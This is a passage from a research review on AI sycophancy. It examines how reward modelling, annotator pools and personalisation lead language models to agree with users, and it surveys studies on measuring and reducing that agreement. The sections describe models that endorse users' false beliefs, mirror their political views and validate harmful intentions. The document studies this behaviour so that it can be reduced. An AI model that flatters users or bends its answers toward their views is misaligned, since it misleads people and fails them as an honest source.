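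These averages matter for the choice between the rules in the previous section. Suppose a developer uses approval as the reward and averages it over annotators. With equal numbers on each side, the balanced reply scores about 0.69 and either one-sided argument scores 0.61. If a share *p* of the annotators is on the liberal side, the liberal argument wins only when

$$0.75p + 0.47(1-p) > 0.69p + 0.68(1-p)$$

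which requires *p* to be above about 78%. The same threshold applies to the conservative argument. Simple averaging would therefore favour the balanced reply unless the annotators were very one-sided. A reward model that predicts each user's own approval would do the opposite, because people on both sides gave their highest average ratings to the argument for their own position. On these figures, personalisation rewards agreement even though most people would accept a balanced reply almost as readily.

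This calculation concerns the reward and does not show that a trained policy would follow it. Stray and colleagues rated existing replies and trained no model. Their participants also judged replies to other people's questions, and people may accept balance more easily there than in their own conversations.

### Whether the user's view changed the answer

A model's answers can match a survey exactly when users express no view, yet shift toward users' views when they do express them. On the education question, such a model might call spending a top priority in 90% of its replies to supporters and 10% of its replies to opponents. Its Wasserstein distance, measured when users express no view, would be 0, but its user-conditioned shift would be 80 points.

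Törnberg and Schimmel, who varied the asker's stated politics, came closest to measuring both quantities together. The models' answers moved an average of 0.081 to the right for a conservative Republican but only 0.010 to the left for a progressive Democrat, measured as a fraction of the maximum Wasserstein distance. An introduction from a university researcher with no stated politics had little effect, so the models were responding to the introduction's political content.

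Among the six models tested, those that leaned further left when the user gave no introduction also tended to move further right when the user was introduced as a conservative. Measuring distance with one neutral question would not have revealed this. But stating a party is a different cue from stating an opinion, so even this study doesn't measure the user-conditioned shift.

| Study | Models trained | What the researchers measured | Variation in the user's view |
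|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | One, on survey answers | Survey answers, general knowledge and free text | None |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | Several, on varied replies | Values expressed in replies | None in the main comparisons |
| Ali and colleagues | Seven, on five treatments of disagreement | Toxicity and emotional awareness | Some hostile prompts, without matching opposites |
| Stray and colleagues | None | Approval from each side | Questions leaned both ways, but the main results compare approval |
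| Törnberg and Schimmel | None | Survey answers | Stated party and ideology |

The experiments that trained models on people's differing judgements did not measure how much a model's answers shift with the user's views. Researchers could start with Ali and colleagues' seven models, each of which exists in versions trained with and without the dissenting ratings. They could give each version matched questions from users with opposite views and compare how much the answers change.

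## Why agreement with the user can survive when disagreement is kept

Methods that keep annotators' disagreement also keep any preference the annotators share, such as preferring replies that side with the user. Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic.

### When training increases agreement

Consider a prompt in which the user states a belief. Let *p* be the probability that the starting model agrees with it, and suppose every other reply corrects the user. Since training multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, the probability of agreement changes by

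$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of *e*<sup>βr</sup> over the agreeing replies, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the same average over the correcting replies, *r* is the reward and β is the optimization strength. Agreement rises exactly when *m*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>0</sub>. Under weak optimization, this reduces to a comparison of average rewards, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition:

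$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{reply agrees}] > \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{reply corrects}]$$

For example, suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and agreeing replies earn 0.5 more than correcting ones. Training raises the rate to 41% at strength 1 and to 66% at strength 3. If the starting model endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to 1.6% at strength 1 and 4.3% at strength 3. The increases are smaller because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when a model almost always gives the same answer.

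The result of strong optimization depends more on the best replies of each kind than on the averages. Suppose every agreeing reply earns 1, while a tenth of the corrections earn 3 and the rest earn 0. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak optimization increases agreement. Once the optimization strength passes about 0.93, the few corrections that earn 3 have enough influence to reduce agreement instead.

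### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Comparing two agreeing replies doesn't show whether annotators value agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model describes annotators' choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds with which they choose agreement:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing reply preferred})}{P(\text{correcting reply preferred})}\right]$$

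This average, *B*, can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but *B* is slightly negative, so weak training would reduce agreement. When the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, *B* and the reward gap can have opposite signs.

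The condition applies separately to each prompt, which matters most for contested questions. Annotators may favour the case for a higher minimum wage when the user supports one, and the case against it when the user opposes one. Including equal numbers of supporters and opponents in the dataset would not cancel this preference, because annotators favour the user's side in both cases. When the condition holds for both kinds of user, weak training makes the model more supportive of the policy when answering supporters and less supportive when answering opponents, so the user-conditioned shift grows.

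### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the condition is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of mostly factual questions and added pressure from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models then scored the replies.

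Each of the three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, gave agreeing replies a higher average score than correcting replies on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They also tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. A second language model wrote several replies to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. Some link was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the replies, but the test does show that a gap measured on one model's replies can predict the direction of change in another's.

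The 30–40% figure could reflect style as well as agreement. The researchers produced the two sets of replies by instructing the language model to support the user for one set and to put accuracy first for the other. The supportive replies may have sounded more encouraging or confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone.

### Two reasons to prefer agreement

Annotators who share the user's misconception will find an agreeing reply more accurate and might choose it for that reason. Others may still prefer that reply because it seems kinder or saves the user embarrassment.

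Keeping disagreement affects these motives differently. Annotators' own views differ, so they partly cancel out in a mixed group. A wish to be supportive always favours agreeing with the user, so adding more annotators who have it doesn't cancel it out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) similarly hypothesises, but doesn't test, that if stress pushes annotators' judgements in a consistent direction, the effect can survive averaging even when they work independently.

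Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies (author-coupled labelling). The annotator then always shares the user's view, so both motives favour agreement. With independent annotators, some will hold the opposite view. The paper doesn't test the conjecture. A direct test would have people judge replies to their own prompts and to other people's, then compare reward models trained on equal amounts of each kind of data.

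### An illustration with invented scores

Suppose a chatbot can argue for or against a higher minimum wage. Each annotator adds 1 point to a reply's score if it matches the annotator's own view and 0.5 points if it matches the user's. These numbers are invented to show how the two motives combine.

Under author-coupled labelling, the agreeing reply scores 1.5 and the other scores 0, a gap of 1.5 in favour of agreement. If the annotators are instead independent and evenly divided, those who share the user's view still give the same scores. Those who don't share it give the agreeing reply 0.5 and the other 1.

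The common ways of using these judgements all favour agreement:

- Averaging gives the agreeing reply 1 and the other 0.5, a gap of 0.5.
- Scoring each reply by its worst-off group gives 0.5 and 0, which is also a gap of 0.5.
- If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, 82% of the first group and 38% of the second choose agreement. The soft label is therefore about 0.60, which corresponds to a gap of 0.40.

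With equal starting odds and strength 1, a policy trained on that soft label would agree with supporters 60% of the time and with opponents 60% of the time. Its user-conditioned shift would be 20 points, even though the annotators were balanced and the soft label recorded their split exactly. At strength 3, the shift would exceed 50 points. Author-coupled labels would produce a shift of about 64 points at strength 1, so in this example independent labelling greatly reduces the shift but doesn't eliminate it.

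A jury can reverse the preference for agreeing with the user, depending on how the developer chooses its members. The table gives the average gap in favour of agreeing with each kind of user. A negative number means a preference for contradicting them.

| Who judges the replies | User supports a higher minimum wage | User opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The user (author-coupled) | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Balanced independent pool | +0.5 | +0.5 |
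| Fixed jury of people who oppose the rise | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Jury chosen to oppose each user | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A fixed jury of opponents contradicts supporters but agrees strongly with fellow opponents. It mainly changes which side the model takes. If a share *s* of the annotators supports the rise, the average reward gap between arguing for it and arguing against it is

$$(2s - 1) \pm 0.5$$

with a plus sign when the user supports the rise and a minus sign when the user opposes it. Changing the annotators changes *s*, which moves both cases by the same amount. The difference between them stays at 1. Choosing a new jury to oppose each user does change the difference, but it produces a chatbot that contradicts everyone, and its answers still depend on the user's opinion.

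Personalisation recreates the author-coupled case, because its reward model learns to predict the user's own preferences.

Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min training removes the shift in this example by applying the worst-off rule to a policy's average scores instead of to single replies. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy under that rule agrees with every user half the time, which gives both camps an average score of 0.75. But this works only if the two camps' scores have a common zero point on every prompt, and comparisons can't provide one.

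### Balanced opinions with the same sycophancy

Recruiting more varied annotators could balance a chatbot's stated opinions without making it less sycophantic. Suppose a chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage in 80% of its replies when the user expresses no view, 95% when the user supports a rise and 55% when the user opposes one. If retraining changes these figures to 50%, 70% and 30%, the gap between its replies to supporters and opponents is still 40 percentage points.

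The shift could even grow. If a user's opinion always moves the log-odds of the model's answer by 0.85, then when neutral support is 80%, supporters see the case for a rise 90% of the time and opponents see it 63% of the time, a shift of 27 points. When neutral support is 50%, the figures are 70% and 30%, a shift of 40 points. The shift is larger because evenly balanced answers are the easiest to move, which is the same effect as the factor *p*(1 − *p*).

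Pooling all the chatbot's conversations would not reveal the problem either. If half its users support the rise and half oppose it, the retrained chatbot argues for it in 50% of all replies. By mirroring each user, it reproduces the range of opinions among them while challenging none of them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) bases its argument on this gap between the answers a model gives across all users and those it gives to one user who has stated a view.

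They conclude that a system's variety across users is not enough. Within a conversation, the chatbot should acknowledge the limits of any one view, make conflicts between values visible, and change its position only for good reasons. For instance, it may change its answer if the user offers new evidence, but not if the user merely repeats the claim or sounds annoyed. They propose a score that separates these two kinds of change. In a small trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models tended to follow the user's view on contested questions and did poorly at changing position for good reasons. The score depends on a judgement about which reasons are good, which the authors accept is open to dispute.

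### Correcting the reward directly

A developer could target the preference for agreement itself instead of changing who judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If all agreeing replies earn 0.5 more than all corrections, λ is 0.5. If training already favours correction, λ is 0 and the reward doesn't change. Among policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would produce, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy the starting model already had.

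The penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, a model could imply agreement through what it leaves out. They didn't train a model with the penalty, but they cite work from 2024 in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several replies. Contested opinions would need a different rule, because agreeing with a user who holds a reasonable view isn't a mistake.

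### What Anthropic's preference data rewarded

The illustration depends on the assumption that annotators like agreement for its own sake. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence of this in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which Siththaranjan and colleagues planted a conflict. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to predict from these comparisons which reply the annotator had preferred.

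Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply annotators preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal. This analysis can't separate the two motives because it doesn't include the annotators' own beliefs.

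In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and paired a helpful correction of each with a persuasive reply that endorsed it. Five crowdworkers, rather than the user who held the misconception, judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise, so independent labelling was not enough to prevent sycophantic choices.

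The crowdworkers may have chosen the sycophantic replies by mistake rather than out of kindness. They couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts to make it convincing. A majority vote could correct these mistakes, like other independent mistakes, better than keeping disagreement would. If 70% of annotators prefer the correction, a soft label preserves a 30% preference for the false claim. But a majority vote would make matters worse if the claim fooled most annotators.

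Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. When researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies endorsed users' wrong answers less often as the number of replies grew. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to their preferences. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so human comparisons were not the only source. These results are for models from 2023.

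### The April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed such behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. That explanation fits their theory, since giving more weight to a reward that favours agreement should produce more agreement.

A company's explanation of one update is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the signal, and it does not show whether preserving disagreement in the feedback would have helped. The conjecture is especially relevant to companies that train on ratings users give in their own conversations, because those ratings are author-coupled by definition.

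### Three datasets compared

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked more broadly whether human preferences reward agreement. Their paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compares HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing chatbots on its website, and Community Alignment is the five-country dataset from Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

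A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last two columns give this gap for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
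|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Annotators preferred the more agreeable reply on average, but the agreement was often deserved. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps between preferred and rejected replies fell to 2.3 points for HH-RLHF, 2.0 for Chatbot Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment. Preferred replies were also less likely to challenge a valid claim. These results are evidence against the explanation that annotators just like flattery.

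Small gaps in the labels may still matter, because a reward model can generalise wrongly from good judgements. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, agreeing with the user is usually accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data could learn to reward agreement in general. Some gaps are also much larger than the averages, such as Chatbot Arena's gap of 23.4 points on invalid moral claims.

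### Whether varied annotators resist flattery

Community Alignment's results are more hopeful. Its annotators, sampled to balance age, gender and ethnicity, slightly preferred the less agreeable reply on invalid moral claims. On users' unsupported claims about themselves, the gap was −7.7 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative annotators and more varied replies may capture preferences against undue validation that other datasets miss.

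If they are right, the illustration's assumption that everyone adds 0.5 for agreeing with the user is wrong. Suppose half the annotators add 0.5 and the other half, who dislike flattery, subtract 0.5. In a balanced pool where this attitude is unrelated to political views, the average gap falls to zero. A jury of people who dislike flattery would favour correction whichever side the user took.

However, most of that benefit would come from recruiting different people rather than from keeping their disagreement, because ordinary averaging also removes the gap in this example. Keeping individual judgements would help mainly if people who dislike flattery were a minority, because a developer could then identify them and give their judgements more weight.

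The comparison between datasets is also weak evidence that varied annotators caused the difference, because much else differed:

- **Replies:** Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, while Community Alignment uses deliberately varied replies from one. Even so, those replies were equally agreeable in about 70% of comparisons, which leaves less room for a gap. Among comparisons where the replies differed, annotators preferred the more agreeable one 52% of the time, against 59% in each of the other datasets.
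- **Topics:** About 37% of the Community Alignment examples involved claims about the user's own character or feelings, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. Factual claims were much more common in the other two.
- **The annotator's role:** HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests, and Chatbot Arena's voters may simply pick the reply they like. Community Alignment may have led people to think more about values.

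The overall gap was small even among the English examples, at 0.7 points, so language doesn't explain it. But the results for American annotators complicate the hopeful reading. They preferred the more agreeable reply by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims and the less agreeable reply by 14.2 points on contested claims about the user's own character or feelings. These figures come from only about 125 and 89 sets of four replies, respectively, so they could change with more data.

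The judging model adds further uncertainty. When two other language models were used as judges, annotators still preferred agreeable replies on average in all three datasets, with gaps of 1.5 to 3.4 points for Community Alignment and 7 to 10 points for the others. But on individual pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, any two of the three judges chose the same reply as more agreeable, or both called a tie, only 54% to 61% of the time.

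Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the datasets but did not train models on them. Training on equal numbers of comparisons from each dataset would show whether Community Alignment's smaller gap leads to a less sycophantic chatbot. But to separate the effect of the annotators, different groups would need to judge the same replies.

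## Tests of these methods on sycophancy

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a chatbot with soft labels, annotator-specific heads, a jury of modelled annotators or a distributional reward model and then measures its sycophancy. The available evidence comes from related methods, including one where a model simulates how other people would react to its advice, and from studies of models that adapt to individual users.

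### Rewards with several parts

Splitting a reward into parts can reduce sycophancy, but researchers have split it by criterion, not by annotator. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) trained five models with a reward made of five terms: resisting pressure, using the context provided, keeping a consistent position, suppressing agreement and getting facts right. Sycophancy fell on all their measures, and by up to 17 points on an outside test in which the user hints at an answer, although training had included no such hints. One of the terms targets agreement directly, so this result doesn't suggest that a reward built from many people's judgements would also reduce sycophancy.

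*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the spread of a model's own answers. Its reward is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research in which people give their own answer and predict what others will answer. Here the model answers the same question several times in place of the survey's respondents. The method reduced sycophancy about as much as training on correct answers did and needed no human labels. But the spread of a model's answers need not match the spread of people's, so the result has little bearing on annotator disagreement.

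In 2023, Sharma and colleagues proposed aggregating the preferences of more people, which is nearly the reverse of keeping disagreement. Aggregation would help mainly with factual mistakes.

### Training on one group's opinions

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, measured models' stated opinions and sycophancy after training. They trained separate copies of four open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, to answer as 13 American groups would, such as Democrats, women or people on low incomes. The training pairs came from the Pew survey questions that Jo also used. For each question, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one.

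The researchers then tested each copy on seven measures of sycophancy. Three used Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and one of these measured how strongly the reply affirmed the poster. The other four used factual questions. One of these measured how much the model's accuracy changed when the user stated a belief, and another measured how often the model dropped a correct answer when the user asked if it was sure. The researchers removed posts that revealed the poster's group, so a copy could not simply recognise the people it had learned to imitate.

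DPO shifted the models' opinions as intended. On questions where the groups disagreed, the copies matched their own group's most common answer 41% of the time, up from 29%, and matched other groups' answers one percentage point less often. Sycophancy didn't consistently rise or fall. Training on Democrats' answers made the models affirm the Reddit authors more, while training on Republicans' answers made them affirm the authors less. Only three of the seven measures depended on the group by more than chance would explain, and sensitivity to a user's stated belief was not among them.

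This supports treating a model's opinions and its response to the user's opinion as separate quantities. The support is limited because the training concerned values while the stated beliefs concerned trivia, and because Zhao and colleagues trained each copy only once. Even the change in affirmation may not be sycophancy. They point out that a model that has absorbed a group's view of family obligations will judge a family quarrel differently, whoever is asking.

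The study does not test keeping disagreement within a group. A group that splits 55 to 45 produces the same kind of training pair as a unanimous one, so each copy learns a group's majority view.

### Asking everyone the advice affects

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, provide the best evidence so far that judging replies from several points of view reduces social sycophancy. They argue that chatbots concentrate on the user and neglect the other people whom the advice affects. Their method uses no human annotators. A frozen copy of the model plays all the people involved, in these steps:

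1. Simulate stakeholders. The frozen copy lists people with an interest in the situation and keeps the three most relevant. When a researcher asked whether to have AI write their conference reviews, it kept the papers' authors, the area chair who oversees the reviews, and the researcher's partner.
2. Sample replies. The model in training writes ten replies. Some answer the user directly, some take a stakeholder's point of view, and some answer a version of the message retold from another person's perspective. Models endorse users so readily that, without this variety, there might be no critical replies to learn from.
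3. Collect vetoes. The frozen copy classifies each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. Each stakeholder, along with a simulated version of the user, then accepts or vetoes that stance.
4. Build pairs. A reply that everyone accepts becomes the preferred reply, and one that anybody vetoes becomes the rejected reply.
5. Train. The model learns from the pairs, and the whole process runs again, for three rounds in total.

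The training loss adds a term to the one for DPO:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

Here *d* is the reward gap that the policy implies between the preferred and rejected replies, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred reply and |*y<sub>w</sub>*| is its length in tokens. DPO can widen the gap just by making the rejected reply less likely. The extra term raises the probability of the preferred reply, and α sets the term's weight.

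As a side effect of training, the models sometimes answered as if they were a character in the user's story and complained of their own hurt feelings. A further round of training cut this from 27% to 5% of Qwen3-8B's replies to users who stated harmful intentions.

### Results on four datasets

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained four models of modest size: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite-4.1-8B. They trained a separate version of each model on each of four datasets, using 1,000 prompts for training and 1,000 new ones for testing. GPT-5-mini judged the replies. The table gives their summary figures.

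| Prompts | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | Distance from the human endorsement rate | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | Endorses the user's action | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Reddit conflicts in which the forum blamed the user | Sides with the user | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| One conflict told by each of the two parties | Clears both narrators | 62.9% | 26.6% |

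For comparison, the researchers tried five prompting methods, such as adding "Be critical" to the message or having the model retell the story in the third person before answering. None did as well across all four datasets. Training the larger Qwen3-32B on the preference pairs made with Qwen3-8B also reduced its sycophancy.

Despite its gains, the trained Qwen3-8B more often blamed users whom the forum had cleared in the Reddit conflicts. It was still more accurate overall than any prompting method, on a score that counts both wrongly blaming users and wrongly clearing them.

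They also tried training a model to be neutral, by preferring replies that took no stance. The judge labeled 96% of its replies to the harmful statements as neutral. But a chatbot can avoid endorsing users and still flatter them, and this one accepted the user's framing and validated the user's feelings far more often than the model trained with stakeholders. When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model answered "Your feelings are valid" and did not address the cheating, while the stakeholder-trained model called cheating "a betrayal of trust".

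### What lies behind the endorsement rates

The first two rows of the results count only replies that openly endorse or criticise the user's action, and most replies do neither. The table below gives a full breakdown for Qwen3-8B, calculated from the shares that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report.

| | Openly endorses | Openly criticises | Endorses by implication | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
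| General advice, before | 9% | 2% | 85% | 4% |
| General advice, after | 14% | 14% | 66% | 6% |
| General advice, human replies | 19% | 19% | 52% | 10% |
| Harmful intentions, before | 8% | 7% | 52% | 33% |
| Harmful intentions, after | 2% | 83% | 5% | 10% |

On general advice, the endorsement rate fell from 83% to 49% after training because open criticism rose about sevenfold, even though open endorsement also became more common. This is an improvement, since all four shares moved towards those in the human replies. On harmful intentions, the change is larger than the summary figure indicates, because implied endorsement nearly disappeared too.

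The close match with the human rate on general advice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose settings that produced it. On a tuning set where humans endorsed users 53% of the time, the model endorsed them 80% of the time with α at 0 (plain DPO), 57% with α at 0.5 and 33% with α at 0.8. The rate also fell with more rounds, from 83% after one to 70% after two and 45% after three. The researchers then discarded the tuning questions and used the same settings on the other three datasets, where the results are more persuasive.

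### A measure of the user-conditioned shift

The conflicts told by both parties come close to measuring the user-conditioned shift. Suppose Anna and Ben each describe their quarrel, and the model tells each narrator either "you were wrong" or "you were not wrong". The shift is how much more often the model sides with Anna when she tells the story than when Ben does. Averaged over many such pairs, it equals

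$$\text{shift} = P(\text{clears both narrators}) - P(\text{blames both narrators})$$

because whenever the model clears one narrator and blames the other, it has sided with the same person both times.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the trained Qwen3-8B blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both, so its average shift was near zero. This is the clearest sign in this literature that training can remove a bias towards whoever is speaking. The two accounts of a quarrel differ in facts and emphasis as well as in who is asking, so some change in the verdict may be reasonable.

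The verdicts can be wrong even if the average shift is zero. If the model clears both narrators in about a quarter of conflicts and blames both in another quarter, it is consistent in only half of them. Deciding each verdict by a coin flip would give the same result. To check for arbitrary answers, the researchers gave the model the same story repeatedly. Two verdicts on the same story agreed 78% of the time, compared with 51% for verdicts on different stories. But this check doesn't show that the model connects Anna's account with Ben's.

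### Plural judgement or just more criticism

The sampled replies include critical ones that the model would rarely write unprompted, so training on them might reduce sycophancy regardless of who judged them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by keeping the sampling the same and asking the model itself which of two replies it preferred. They also prompted the untrained model to consider the people affected. The table gives endorsement rates for Qwen3-8B.

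| Version | General advice | Harmful intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83% | 52% |
| Prompt to consider other people | 68% | 13% |
| Trained on the model's own preferences | 89% | 59% |
| Trained on stakeholders' vetoes | 49% | 3% |
| Target | 50% | 0% |

Supplying critical replies did not reduce sycophancy by itself, because the model's own preferences left it slightly more inclined to endorse users. Adding the vetoes did reduce it. The prompt alone achieved most of the reduction on harmful intentions but less than half of it on general advice.

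Stakeholders often vetoed critical replies too, so whether criticism was acceptable apparently depended on the situation. In the first round of training on general advice, 84% of critical replies and 85% of endorsing ones drew a veto from at least one stakeholder. By the third round, the figures were 68% and 75%.

Whether the method needs several stakeholders remains untested. A single simulated outsider, or one judge asked to be fair to everyone, might have worked as well. The comparison changed two things at once, since the judges no longer took the user's side and there were more of them. Testing a version with one stakeholder, and another in which a majority of stakeholders decided, would separate the benefit of having many viewpoints from that of having any viewpoint other than the user's.

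In another comparison, the researchers paired each question with one person's reply and marked the model replies that took the same stance as preferred. On general advice, the trained model endorsed users 89% of the time, more than before training. By the third round it ranked its training pairs perfectly, so it had probably memorised individual people's stances. With only one human reply per question, it could not learn how divided people were. Several replies per question would have made this a test of soft labels.

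### How far the result carries over

The method resembles jury learning, with the people in the story as jurors, but it is only partly comparable to keeping annotators' disagreement. The model in training simulates these stakeholders, so no human judges anything, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated stakeholders may share the model's stereotypes. The stakeholders also judge only whether endorsement or criticism is acceptable, so a thoughtful criticism and a careless one get the same vote.

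The procedure then discards the disagreement it has simulated. One veto out of four has the same effect as four out of four, and the pair has an ordinary preferred and rejected reply. The trained model learns a single stance for each situation. The researchers say they aim only to reduce sycophancy, not to capture the full range of perspectives.

Requiring unanimity also gives the simulated user a veto over criticism. When the researchers used an AI coding tool to adapt the method to other models, they allowed the tool to drop the user's vote if it blocked almost every critical reply. With the settings for Qwen, Llama 3.1 8B's stakeholders had vetoed all its replies, leaving nothing to train on. Whether such a method works can therefore depend on who votes and how the votes are combined.

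The results weaken the idea that social sycophancy is unavoidable when answers can't be checked. A model can use its own judgement of other people's interests as a training signal, with little loss of other abilities. Instruction-following scores didn't fall significantly for three of the four models, and Phi-4 lost at most about 5 points. Human annotators might provide a better signal, but only if developers asked them to judge replies from someone else's position or chose annotators who would do so anyway.

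### Fitting the reward to the user

Like author-coupled labelling, a personalised reward could increase sycophancy, because the chatbot would learn to please the person it is talking to. The best-known evidence concerns personal information in the model's context (the text it reads before replying).

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of about 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without this history, and a language model judged whether the replies were too agreeable. Supplying a memory profile, a summary of what the history revealed about the user, increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15%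 more agreeable even after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come simply from the length of the context.

The study also asked participants to rate how well explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Explanations moved towards a user's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Participants said GPT-4.1 Mini had inferred their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. Better personalisation could therefore make this mirroring more common.

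Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular persona, and gave them to 14 models with different material placed before each message. The table shows the change in the share of replies in which the model agreed when it should not have.

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
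|---|---|
| Profile of this user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of this user, then a long conversation with them | +3.53 points |
| Profile of this user, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| Long conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long technical conversation | −1.45 points |

The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a model from 2024. The control conditions show that the profile has to fit the user and that a long context alone does not explain the increase. The effect is largest when the profile comes directly before the message. A long personal conversation, by contrast, increased inappropriate agreement even when it came from a different persona. The messages were meant to invite agreement, so the figures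 measure how easily a profile influences a model, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

Both studies changed the context but not the reward. They show that models can already use personal information to agree with people, even without being trained on that user's preferences. A personalised reward might strengthen this tendency, but it might also weaken it for users who consistently prefer correction, because their reward model would learn that preference.

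### Tests of personalised reward models

Published tests of personalised reward models have measured side effects other than sycophancy. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets, using the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. One dataset used eight existing reward models as simulated users, one of which disagreed with the majority on two-thirds of the pairs. An ordinary reward model failed to predict that user's choices, while a separate reward model for each user succeeded, so personalisation protected a minority view.

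Dong and colleagues also found that fitting a reward model to individual users lowered its scores on safety and reasoning, which it had already been trained for, by up to 20%. The losses appeared on the two synthetic datasets, where users disagreed a lot, but not on the human one, where five annotators mostly agreed. Fitting a reward model to one person can therefore weaken its general abilities. Agreement with false claims could grow in the same way, but the researchers didn't measure this or train chatbots on the rewards.

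Other papers mention the danger but don't test it. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on a user's past feedback may amplify extreme preferences, and suggests combining it with a shared safety model. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) lists echo chambers among its risks.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

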